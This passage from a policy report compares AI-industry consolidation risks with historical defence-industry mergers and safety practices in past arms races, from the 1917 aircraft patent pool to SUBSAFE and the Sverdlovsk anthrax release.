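The survey also helps in assessing whether consolidation would be worth its risks. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, experts expected the probability of catastrophe from competition to fall from 16.6 to 7 percent, and from the concentration of power to fall only from 18 to 11 percent. A merger that reduced racing by concentrating power would therefore replace a risk that experts think precautions can more than halve with one they think precautions would reduce less.

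This comparison is rough. The survey did not specify the precautions, so experts may have imagined different policies. Some may have expected governments to limit racing by merging developers, and others through regulation or treaties. The groups of experts who rated the two risks also only partly overlapped.

The survey's definition of competitive dynamics combines companies and states, so the ratings don't show which kind of competition worried experts more. Their written comments don't show this either, because the race pressures and advantages of moving first that they mention could apply to a company seeking customers or a government seeking military superiority. In a future survey, researchers could separate the two by asking experts to rate the danger twice, first supposing that states cooperate while companies still compete, and then the reverse.

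## Industrial concentration in past wars and arms races

Governments have long had to decide whether to merge competing arms suppliers, favour one of them, or spread orders among many. In the American and British cases below, the biggest waves of mergers came when states were cutting their orders, which suggests that military rivalry does not reliably concentrate industries. When states were arming, large firms got most of the work, but separate suppliers still had enough business to survive without merging.

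### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

As the United States prepared to enter the First World War, its aircraft makers were fighting over patents. Two companies, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, controlled the most important ones. In March 1917 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government body, proposed that manufacturers put their patents into a common pool. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, NACA promised larger orders to firms that agreed and threatened to take the patents of those that refused. Wright-Martin had asked for a royalty of 5 percent, and NACA offered 1.25 percent. Wright-Martin and Curtiss accepted in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Other large manufacturers joined in July.

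The military reason for the patent pool was quick access to technology. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* describes how the pool, which soon held nearly 200 patents, spared the government individual negotiations and long lawsuits. The manufacturers ran the pool through a new body, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. They held shares in the association and paid it a fee for every aircraft they built, according to SNAC's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association*.

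The pool combined patents and left the number of companies unchanged. It probably made competition easier, because a member no longer needed a separate licence from each patent owner. Newspapers and members of Congress still attacked it as an "air trust". The Justice Department ended it in 1975, when its members included 19 of the largest aerospace firms.

Pooling patents also could not fix every cause of American unreadiness. Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) attributes the unreadiness partly to the army's neglect of aviation and to factories that struggled to build European designs even under licence.

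### The founding of RCA

Two years later, the US Navy helped create a national champion in radio. The leading American radio company, American Marconi, was largely British-owned and British-managed. Its British parent wanted exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful long-distance transmitter made by General Electric. According to United States Early Radio History, an online archive, the parent company offered just over $3 million for 24 of them.

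In April 1919 two naval officers, Stanford Hooper and William Bullard, asked General Electric not to go through with a planned sale. Bullard wanted long-distance radio to stay under American control. The trade magazine TWICE quotes the officers' proposal for an American company "strong enough to deal with the Marconi Companies as an equal". A participant recalled in Radio Broadcast that General Electric's representative, Owen Young, came to think it would be unpatriotic to continue with the sale. The government also heavily pressured American Marconi to sell its business to an American firm.

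The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919, with General Electric as its main shareholder. RCA acquired American Marconi's assets within a month, according to *RCA Corporation*. The United States still had one dominant radio company after the Navy intervened, but its owners were now American.

The 1917 pool had opened its patents to many manufacturers, but RCA's agreements gathered radio patents around a single operator and did more to reduce competition. RCA and General Electric licensed their long-distance radio patents to each other, and the telephone company AT&T joined the arrangement a year later. In 1932 an antitrust settlement forced RCA's corporate partners to give up their shares in RCA.

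Military rivalry explains only part of this. The foreign power at issue was Britain, an American ally in the war that had just ended, so the Navy feared dependence more than attack. There was also an earlier commercial plan for a radio monopoly. A timeline from The College of New Jersey records that in June 1915 an American Marconi executive proposed that his company and General Electric form one jointly. The Navy may therefore have had more influence over who owned the dominant company than over whether one formed.

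### Britain's aircraft mergers

Britain is the clearest case of a government using contracts to merge firms. *The Formation of the British Aircraft Corporation* counts 27 airframe makers and eight aero-engine makers at the end of the Second World War. *Hawker Siddeley Aviation*, a Grace's Guide article, counts about 15 aircraft companies left by the late 1950s, while another article on the site counts about 20. By the end of 1960, most of the industry belonged to five groups: two for airframes, two for engines and one for helicopters.

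The government had planned this for three years. *The Aircraft Industry* (July 1957), a secret Cabinet memorandum from the Ministry of Supply, recommended using persuasion and contracts to create "units which are fewer in number but larger in size". That September, officials told manufacturers that only a consortium would win the contract to replace the Canberra bomber. In May 1958 the government announced that it would fund work only at firms that agreed to merge.

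Duncan Sandys, who became minister of aviation in 1959, ruled out legal powers to force mergers, but he hardly needed them because the companies depended on the government for both military and civil projects. Vickers-Armstrongs won the bomber contract in January 1959, with English Electric as its subcontractor. In 1960 the two companies and Bristol combined their aircraft businesses as the British Aircraft Corporation. Hawker Siddeley, the other main airframe group, bought Folland, de Havilland and Blackburn. Handley Page refused to join either group, and Short Brothers in Belfast already belonged to the state.

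The memorandum gave a military reason for supporting the industry, which supplied the means to deliver and defend Britain's nuclear weapons, but the reason for shrinking the industry was a fall in military orders. The 1957 defence review, which Sandys led, concluded that missiles would replace manned aircraft, and the government cancelled most new military aircraft projects. Two years later, Sandys told Parliament that there were "too many firms chasing too few orders" (Hansard, 1959).

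The Ministry of Supply worried most about competition from the aircraft industry of the United States, Britain's ally. The memorandum mentioned the Soviet Union only as a future competitor in the aircraft business. The American military had ordered more than 850 of a version of Boeing's Stratocruiser airliner, while the Royal Air Force's transport command had ordered 20 Britannias and 13 Comets. A development cost of £10 million would have added less than £12,000 to the price of each aircraft if spread over 850, but £500,000 if spread over 20. Merging British firms would save money by reducing the number of competing designs, but it would not create more customers.

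By 1966 the merged companies faced the same problem. The government had cancelled the Canberra's replacement, the TSR2, in 1965. Hansard (1966) records a new minister, Frederick Mulley, describing spiralling costs, financial losses on civil aircraft and a home market too small to pay for new designs. He accepted a government inquiry's advice that Britain should develop aircraft with European partners. In 1977 the government nationalised both airframe groups and combined them with Scottish Aviation to form British Aerospace.

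The firms had also relied on promises that did not bind later ministers. The Spectator (1960) reported that they had merged in the hope of larger orders and help with development costs, but that the prime minister soon moved Sandys to another post and replaced him with an advocate of lower spending. A company that merges to win state support cannot easily undo the merger if the support disappears.

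### American contracts in the Second World War

When the United States rearmed quickly in 1940, most of the contract money went to a small number of firms. From June to December, the army and navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts (those made directly with the government). Twenty firms received 60 percent of the money and 100 firms received 86.4 percent, according to an official history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020). Purchasing officers were personally responsible for completing the contracts, and they thought a few large firms were more likely to deliver on time than many small ones.

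A small group of suppliers also had an advantage because of their experience. Time magazine reported that six corporations held 31.3 percent of the supply contracts issued in the year to May 1941, and that 50 others held a further 43 percent. Bethlehem Steel alone had 9.4 percent. The magazine attributed this to how few American companies knew how to make munitions. Cautious purchasing officers and a shortage of experienced suppliers can therefore concentrate contracts even when a government has no policy of creating national champions.

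Senators feared that this would damage small businesses permanently. Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming warned that letting them fail would lead to "total government". In 1942 Congress created the Smaller War Plants Corporation to help small manufacturers win war work. Its best-known report was *Economic Concentration and World War II*, by Rose, Houghton and Blair (1946). Firms with fewer than 500 employees accounted for 52 percent of manufacturing in 1939 but less than 40 percent in 1944.

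These figures come from an agency whose job was to defend small firms, though the contract data also show that orders went mainly to large companies. More importantly, the figures cover the peak of war production, when shipyards and aircraft factories employed far more people than they would in peacetime. A report published in January 1946 came too early to show whether small firms would regain their share.

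Later figures suggest that concentration in defence contracts fell below its wartime level. The five largest suppliers in *Time*'s list held 28 percent of contracts in the year to May 1941. In 1990, after four decades of the Cold War, the five largest held 21.7 percent, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018). The comparison is rough, because the two lists cover different goods and services and leave out the years in between.

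The government also paid for research on an unusual scale. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid companies and universities to do war research. The office signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). Wartime patenting rose sharply, and the spending stimulated centres of innovation whose discoveries and related employment kept growing after the war.

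That is evidence of lasting geographic concentration, which is different from consolidation because many competing firms can share a city, as AI companies do in San Francisco. Ownership of the research results matters more for competition than location does. When the Smaller War Plants Corporation published its report, Time quoted Senator James Murray's complaint that large corporations were receiving patents on research that taxpayers had funded. A firm that keeps such patents has an advantage long after the research contract ends.

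In Britain, rearmament brought new producers into the aircraft industry. According to the RAF Museum's *Records of the British Aviation Industry*, aircraft makers merged in the 1920s and early 1930s as they competed for a few government contracts. When war threatened, the state built "shadow factories" and hired firms from related industries, such as car makers, to run them. Officials wanted to produce more aircraft and to spread production across many places so that an enemy attack would not stop it. After the war the industry shrank again.

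### After the Cold War

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon expected to buy fewer weapons. In 1993 its leaders invited defence executives to a dinner, later known as the "Last Supper", and told them there would not be enough orders to keep all their companies in business. Many mergers followed. The Department of Defense later described the results in its *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). According to a law firm's summary of that report, Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition within the Defense* (2022), the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

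The mergers might well have happened without the dinner. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes that Pentagon policy caused them and argues that other decisions and trends mattered at least as much. Falling demand gave companies their own reason to merge. The Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers by assuring executives that the department would not object, but the number of mergers does not measure how much the encouragement mattered.

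The totals of 51 and five also do not measure how much choice the Pentagon has when it buys a particular product. Acquisition Talk's *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) quotes the Pentagon's figures for individual types of weapon. The table adds the lowest Herfindahl-Hirschman index possible for the number of suppliers in each market, which assumes they are equal in size.

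| Market | Suppliers about three decades earlier | Suppliers in the 2022 report | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 769, rising to 3,333 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 1,250, rising to 3,333 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 | 1,250, rising to 2,500 |

The index for all three markets is now well above 1,800, the threshold for high concentration. But the five largest contractors received only 31.3 percent of all Pentagon contract dollars in 2000, up from 21.7 percent in 1990. However the five divided that share, the index for military contracts as a whole must have been below 1,000. A government can therefore have many suppliers overall but almost no choice of supplier for a particular weapon, such as a missile.

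### Whether rivalry keeps suppliers separate

The timing of these mergers supports the idea that intense rivalry preserves parallel suppliers and that suppliers merge when budgets are cut. British aircraft makers merged in the interwar years, when budgets were small, and again after 1957. American contractors merged after the Cold War, and the United States still had 13 suppliers of tactical missiles around 1990. A state that expects a war has reason to keep several suppliers, since one design may fail and one factory may not produce enough.

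Britain merged its aircraft companies in the middle of the Cold War, while rivalry with the Soviet Union was still intense. The government had decided to meet that rivalry with missiles instead of new bombers and fighters. Aircraft makers' prospects depended on the demand for aircraft relative to the cost of designing them. Military rivalry can therefore lead to fewer suppliers in one industry and growth in another.

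Suppliers that leave the defence industry may also not return when military competition resumes. American defence spending rose steeply after 2001, but the number of prime contractors had fallen to five by 2015. A new competitor needs expensive factories, skilled workers and expertise in Pentagon rules, and it may wait years for a contract. As the United States sent weapons to Ukraine, Thropp (2023) reported a Pentagon official's concern that having fewer contractors limited everybody's ability to increase production.

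By then American officials, who had encouraged mergers after the Cold War, had begun to resist them to preserve competition among suppliers for the next rivalry. Lockheed Martin abandoned its planned purchase of the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022 after antitrust officials sued to stop it. The same month, the White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding our National Security* (2022) described extreme consolidation as a risk to national security.

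### What the American mergers did to purchasing

The 1990s mergers among defence contractors had a clearer effect on how the Pentagon bought weapons than on what it paid for them. Carril and Duggan (2018), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, estimate these effects from detailed records of Pentagon contracts, using the fact that a merger affects some products more than others. If one firm sells 30 percent of a type of missile and another sells 20 percent, their merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for that missile by 1,200 points (2 × 30 × 20). It adds nothing in a market where only one of them was active. Comparing such markets can separate the effect of mergers from changes that affected the whole industry, such as budget cuts. The method is less reliable if the markets with the most mergers were also changing in other ways.

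Carril and Duggan find that consolidation increased the share of spending that the Pentagon awarded without competition or after receiving only one bid. It also shifted spending from fixed-price contracts, under which the company bears any extra cost, to cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the company's costs plus a fee.

They find no evidence that the mergers significantly raised the cost of large weapon systems or total spending in the affected markets. They argue this is because the government is often the only customer, so a merged company cannot threaten to sell elsewhere. According to JD Supra's *Report on the State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, the Pentagon's 2022 report also found no significant link between consolidation and higher prices. Neither result rules out other harms, such as slower innovation or less capacity to increase production.

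The change in contracts could affect safety investment in either direction. A developer with a cost-plus contract can pass on the cost of extra tests if the government agrees to them, while a developer with a fixed-price contract pays for them out of its profits. But a company that recovers all its costs has less reason to avoid expensive mistakes. Carril and Duggan study purchasing and do not measure safety.

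### Which features carry over to AI

These cases apply less fully to AI because leading developers sell mainly to businesses and consumers. The Pentagon is the only American customer for many weapons, and military work made up about 70 percent of the British aircraft industry's output before the 1957 review. Both governments could therefore reshape an industry by choosing where to place orders. A government would find it harder to force AI developers to merge by withholding contracts. Anthropic lost business when the Pentagon banned it, but the ban did not force it to merge or close. Carril and Duggan's reassuring result on costs may also not hold for AI, because a merged developer could sell to other customers if the government refused to pay its price.

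High fixed costs are a closer parallel between defense firms and AI developers. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*, a shipyard that can build submarines costs billions of dollars, which keeps new firms out. Training costs are rising too, so AI developers might merge for commercial reasons, as British aircraft makers had reason to do. A government might then describe the merger as strategic. But a trained model can serve millions of extra users without a new design, although each use still consumes computing power. A large market can therefore support several expensive models.

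Every member of the 1917 patent pool could use the same patent at the same time. Governments could share AI research methods among developers in a similar way, though foreign rivals might learn them too. But two developers cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once, so a government that pools computing power must decide who gets it. If it gives most of it to one developer, the others may fall behind even if they remain independent. RCA's patents had a similar effect when the company and its partners controlled access to them.

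Civilian markets can also protect developers from military budget cuts. British aircraft makers tried to replace lost military orders with airliners, but Sandys told Parliament in 1959 that civil demand would not make up the difference for some time. AI developers would face a similar problem if commercial revenue or private investment fell sharply, since they depend on that money for training. Several might then need a buyer or a rescue at once. A government worried about a foreign rival would have to choose between paying to keep them separate and encouraging them to merge. The British and American governments mostly chose mergers when they faced this choice.

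## Safety work in past arms races

Military rivalry has led states both to cut safety work and to fund it, sometimes within a single programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, quickly investigated a remote risk of global catastrophe but left much of its toxic and radioactive waste for later generations to deal with.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen or the sea's hydrogen, and the reaction might then spread around the planet. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who led Teller's group, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. The physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced them,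 including Teller, that a runaway explosion was impossible.

A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, wrote up the argument against this happening in 1946, deliberately overestimating the danger where they were unsure. They still concluded, in a report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the air would always radiate away more energy than the reactions supplied. The margin was narrowest above about 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No planned bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The physicists recommended more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

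In a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton gave three in a million as the highest risk he would have accepted of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. Popular accounts often present this limit as the Manhattan Project scientists' estimate of the risk, but it did not come from a calculation.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the episode as an example of speed taking priority over safety. They write that Teller urged the government to delay, and that he and his colleagues remained worried until the first test in July 1945. But Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, said in an interview quoted in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* that he had been completely certain before the test. Teller did write in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known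 facts. This is still weak evidence that rivalry with Germany overrode a serious warning.

Ord objects that secrecy prevented outside review, and that scientists who wanted the bomb for their country may have been too easily reassured. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis, or that a "red team" could have argued against proceeding. He also points to the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which exploded with three times the predicted force because physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The ignition calculation was less exposed to this kind of error because it assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected, but a second team would still have required few resources.

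Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk destroying humanity. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with that view would stop racing if the danger were large enough. However, checking the danger took only a few physicists and did not delay the bomb. The episode therefore shows that rivals may do safety work on a hazard that would kill them too when the work needs few people and causes no delay, but it does not show that they would accept a major delay.

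### Health protection under a deadline

The Manhattan Project spent heavily to protect workers where radiation would otherwise have stopped production. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont built reactors to make plutonium and plants to separate it from spent fuel. Operators ran the separation plants by remote control from behind thick concrete. According to the Department of Energy (2010), precautions against radiation influenced every aspect of the plants' design.

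Protection at Los Alamos was less thorough, and the Department of Energy describes early methods of handling large radioactive sources there as crude. Two physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, received fatal doses of radiation in separate accidents while bringing material close to a plutonium core by hand to see how near it was to a chain reaction. Both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender, so the wartime deadline did not directly cause them, though wartime habits may have persisted. After Slotin's death in May 1946, the laboratory switched to running such experiments by remote control.

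The project took less care of people who did not work for it. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how long it stayed in the body, which would help them set exposure limits for workers. A presidential advisory committee investigated the injections in the 1990s and found that the doctors had not properly informed the patients.

Hanford's managers considered some risks to the public. They planned to hold the reactors' cooling water in basins before returning it to the Columbia River, so that part of its radioactivity would decay. But the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* says that the managers put off dealing with the chemical waste until after the war. The clean-up continues more than 70 years later, at great cost. The military got its plutonium on time, but later taxpayers and local residents bore much of the burden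 of the delay.

### DuPont's extra fuel tubes

At Hanford, extra caution also helped the project meet its deadline. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that the project had no time to build another pilot plant or rigorously test solutions to many new engineering problems. DuPont's engineers instead allowed for mistakes by giving each reactor many more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary. George Graves, one of the engineers, pressed especially hard for the extra tubes, according to the foundation's *The Control Room*.

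Several physicists thought DuPont was too careful. Eugene Wigner claimed that the company had delayed the project by four months, and he and Enrico Fermi considered its precision standards too strict. An outside reviewer found that DuPont had already relaxed some standards to save time and advised it to look for more opportunities to do so.

In September 1944 the first of the reactors, B Reactor, started up, ran for a few hours and then lost power. Fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. When the xenon decayed, the reactor restarted, but more xenon soon shut it down again. Only more uranium could overcome the effect. The reactor had 2,004 tubes, 400 to 500 more than the original plan required, depending on the account. Workers connected the spare tubes to the water supply and loaded them with uranium, and the reactor reached full power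 in February 1945.

This caution may have come from DuPont's peacetime standards rather than from rivalry with Germany. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* describes a margin of about a third as normal practice in chemical engineering. Caution was also cheap for DuPont because, under the contract, the government paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The extra tubes were an investment in reliability that helped produce plutonium, so the army had a clear reason to pay for them. It had much less reason to treat the waste quickly, because doing so would not have helped it build a bomb sooner.

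### Accidents with nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, American bombers often carried nuclear weapons in flight so that a Soviet surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. These flights made the weapons easier to use in a war but also made accidents more likely. In January 1961, a B-52 on one of these missions broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

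Two more bombers crashed, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both accidents, conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The United States stopped routinely flying bombers with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash. By then it also had many long-range missiles, so giving up the flights reduced its readiness less than it would have a decade earlier.

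The American military was slow to adopt permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Commanders feared that a lost code or broken lock would stop them from firing in a war. Members of Congress who visited American allies in Europe in 1960 were alarmed by how few guards controlled the nuclear weapons there, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons assigned to NATO forces. Bombers and land-based missiles in the United States got similar controls mostly in the 1970s, and American missile submarines went without such locks throughout the Cold War.

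Using safer explosives also meant giving up some performance. In 1990 an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress that the navy had kept a more easily detonated explosive in its newest Trident warheads. The navy put performance ahead of safety because a safer explosive was heavier, so each missile would have had a shorter range or carried fewer warheads.

### Did the safeguards work?

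Political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that organisations with competing goals tend to hide their near-misses. Commanders want their weapons to be safe but also ready for immediate use, and officers who report mistakes may damage their careers. Secrecy then keeps outsiders from learning about the mistakes.

One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. A faulty alarm system at another base, in Wisconsin, signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found many such incidents in military records decades later.

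Other researchers are more optimistic about organisations that operate dangerous technology. Todd La Porte and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents are rare despite constant danger. They credit repeated training, backup systems, and managers who reward staff for reporting mistakes. On this view, near-misses can be a sign that safeguards work, because something or someone kept each accident from becoming a disaster.

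The Pentagon has published a list of 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That record is reassuring, but it does not rule out a substantial risk in each accident. If each had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding one every time. The record is even weaker evidence of safety because the bombs in some of the early accidents did not contain their nuclear cores and could not have caused a nuclear explosion.

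The accidents at Palomares and Thule provide more direct evidence that safety design works. Engineers had designed the bombs so that an explosion starting at one point would not set off a nuclear reaction, and neither accident caused one. But that design offered little protection against an electrical fault like the one feared at Goldsboro, or against an officer who used a weapon without permission. Preventing one type of accident through good engineering therefore does not refute Sagan's argument about what organisations fail to notice or report.

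### Submarines after the Thresher disaster

The American submarine force made large safety improvements during the Cold War. In April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial, killing all 129 people aboard. The navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. Investigators believed that seawater then damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that the crew could not bring the submarine to the surface.

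The shipyard had already found faulty pipe joints on Thresher. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints, but only where testing would not delay the submarine. About 14 percent fell below standard. If the untested joints were faulty at the same rate, Thresher had more than 400 bad joints.

In December 1963, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme limited to keeping water out of submarines and getting them back to the surface if flooding starts. Shipyards must document the materials, work and tests for every relevant part. A submarine project's manager cannot waive a requirement without approval from independent engineers, and separate safety staff audit the work. Until shipyards had made the required changes, the navy restricted existing submarines to shallower depths, even though this reduced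 their military value.

Sullivan said the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification because the navy had postponed part of the work to return it to service sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so certification might not have saved it.

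The comparison exaggerates the programme's effect, because submarines had already become safer. The United States lost three submarines, including Thresher, between the end of the Second World War and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. No certified submarine has sunk at sea, though better designs and more experience might explain part of the improvement.

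The Soviet navy faced similar military pressure and had many more serious accidents. Its first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, went into service without a backup cooling system for its reactors. When a reactor lost its coolant in July 1961, crew members improvised a replacement, and eight died of radiation poisoning within weeks. K-8 sank after a fire in 1970, with 52 deaths, as did Komsomolets in 1989, with 42. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, so accident totals do not show how much riskier each Soviet submarine was.

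The sinking of the Soviet submarine K-429 in 1983 shows more clearly how the two navies differed. Commanders ordered it to sea with a crew assembled at short notice from several vessels. The captain objected but obeyed. The submarine took in water through an open ventilation system on its first dive, and 16 men died. The U.S. Navy's SUBSAFE program gives people outside the chain of command the power to stop a submarine from sailing with unsafe equipment, though it does not cover the choice of crew.

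### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The United States and the Soviet Union both lost astronauts in 1967 while racing to the Moon. On 27 January, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three Americans during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which made ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. Because the rocket contained no fuel, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous.

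On 24 April 1967, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 1 failed. Soviet managers had launched him even though all three attempts to test the spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong. One spacecraft had gone out of control in orbit, a rocket had exploded on the launch pad, and the third flight had ended with a hole in the heat shield.

Both countries then stopped flying people for well over a year and resumed in October 1968. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outward within seconds, removed many flammable materials, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. Soviet engineers enlarged the parachute container and made several flights without crews. The race had encouraged both programmes to take risks, but they still paused for a long time after fatal accidents.

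The American programme faced more outside scrutiny than the Soviet one. Congress held public hearings that revealed an earlier internal review criticising the spacecraft's manufacturer. In 1968 Congress created an independent panel to advise NASA on safety. The Soviet Union announced Komarov's death but did not give a full public account of the causes. In 1971, three more Soviet cosmonauts died when Soyuz 11 lost its air. They had no pressure suits, because three people in suits would not fit in the cabin. Soviet engineers then reduced the crew to two and gave them suits.

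Secrecy also kept the Americans from learning about a relevant accident. The trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed this until 1986. Knowing about it might have helped NASA, but American engineers already had reports of oxygen fires in their own test chambers, and NASA still did not treat the Apollo 1 rehearsal as dangerous.

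### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated after the Cold War and published their results in *Science* in 1994. They identified 77 victims, 66 of whom had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. This pattern ruled out the official explanation of contaminated meat.

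Secrecy made the accident more dangerous. Antibiotics can treat anthrax if patients get them early, but local doctors did not know about the release. They recognised the disease only when a pathologist examined one of the dead about a week later. The security services confiscated hospital records, and the government maintained the false explanation until the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

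The Soviet Union had agreed by treaty not to make biological weapons, so an honest report would have exposed a violation. The programme's managers could still correct faults privately, but no outsider could check whether they had. The programme then expanded during the 1980s. Rivalry with the United States had led the state to fund a dangerous technology and gave it a strong reason to hide the harm.

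### Conditions that favour safety work

The cases suggest four conditions that affect how much safety work a military rivalry produces. The table compares them in simplified form.

| Case | Who bore most of the hazard | Was failure visible? | Could independent inspectors stop work? | How secret was the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's extra tubes | The military buyer | Yes, immediately | No, but DuPont controlled the design | Very |
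| Hanford's waste | Local residents and later taxpayers | Only slowly | No | Very |
| US submarines after 1963 | The navy's crews | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Soviet submarines | The navy's crews | Yes, within the navy | Rarely | Very |
| Apollo after the fire | Astronauts | Yes, publicly | Partly | Little |
| Sverdlovsk | Residents and farmers | Officials hid it | No | Very |

A military has the strongest reason to pay for safety when an accident would kill its own people or disable a weapon it needs. At Hanford, the army paid for a margin that protected production, but it postponed treating the waste. Soviet submarine accidents show that danger to a state's own forces does not ensure good safety work.

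Visible failures make it harder to continue as before. Thresher, Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 all led to costly changes, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also followed incidents. Learning from failures is little help with a rare catastrophe, which may leave nobody able to make changes afterward. The ignition calculation is the only case here in which people investigated such a danger before any accident had warned of it.

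The power to stop work seems to explain much of the difference between the two submarine forces, though the Soviet Union also had less money and different technology. Thresher's inspectors lacked that power, so after finding defects in its joints they could not delay the submarine to look for more. The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction with AI by creating a new board that can waive requirements.

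Safety work can proceed in secret. DuPont added its extra tubes in near-total secrecy, and the US Navy made its submarines safer while keeping most records of the Thresher inquiry classified for decades. In both cases, the people who knew about the problem had the authority and the motive to correct it. Secrecy does the most harm when the victims are outsiders, as in Sverdlovsk, because it prevents them from protecting themselves or demanding changes.

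### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often military rivalry reduces safety work. The cases are well known mostly because something went badly wrong or a safeguard worked dramatically. Historians write less about programmes that quietly did enough safety work, and governments may still be hiding some accidents. Most of the cases also involve the same two states during the same few decades, so they are not independent. Emery-Xu and colleagues use selected cases to illustrate their model rather than to test it, and Ord warns against treating the history of the atomic bomb as a map for later technologies.

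A better test would compare accident rates in the same force during periods of high and low rivalry, adjusting for training, equipment and how often it operated. Aviation has some of the best data because armed forces record accidents per flight hour. In 2020 a national commission attributed a rise in American military aircraft accidents to heavy workloads and unpredictable budgets, among other causes. It did not separate rivalry from other reasons for the workloads.

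Statistical evidence is stronger for commercial pressure. In a 1990 study of 35 American airlines over three decades, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have higher accident rates, especially if they were small. This suggests that financial weakness can reduce safety even where crashes are visible and inspectors can ground aircraft. Rose measured profits rather than the strength of competition, so a profitable company in an intense race might behave differently.

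## Pentagon procurement and mergers among American AI developers

The Pentagon has less power over AI developers than over arms makers, but it has changed which developers supply the military and on what terms.

### How concentrated the industry is

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates Herfindahl-Hirschman indices for each stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. At the three stages closest to the customer, the index is below 1,800, the US threshold for high concentration.

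| Market | Basis of the shares | Index | Number of equal firms with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Number of frontier models released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Model usage | Activity on one platform, OpenRouter, in July 2026 | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |

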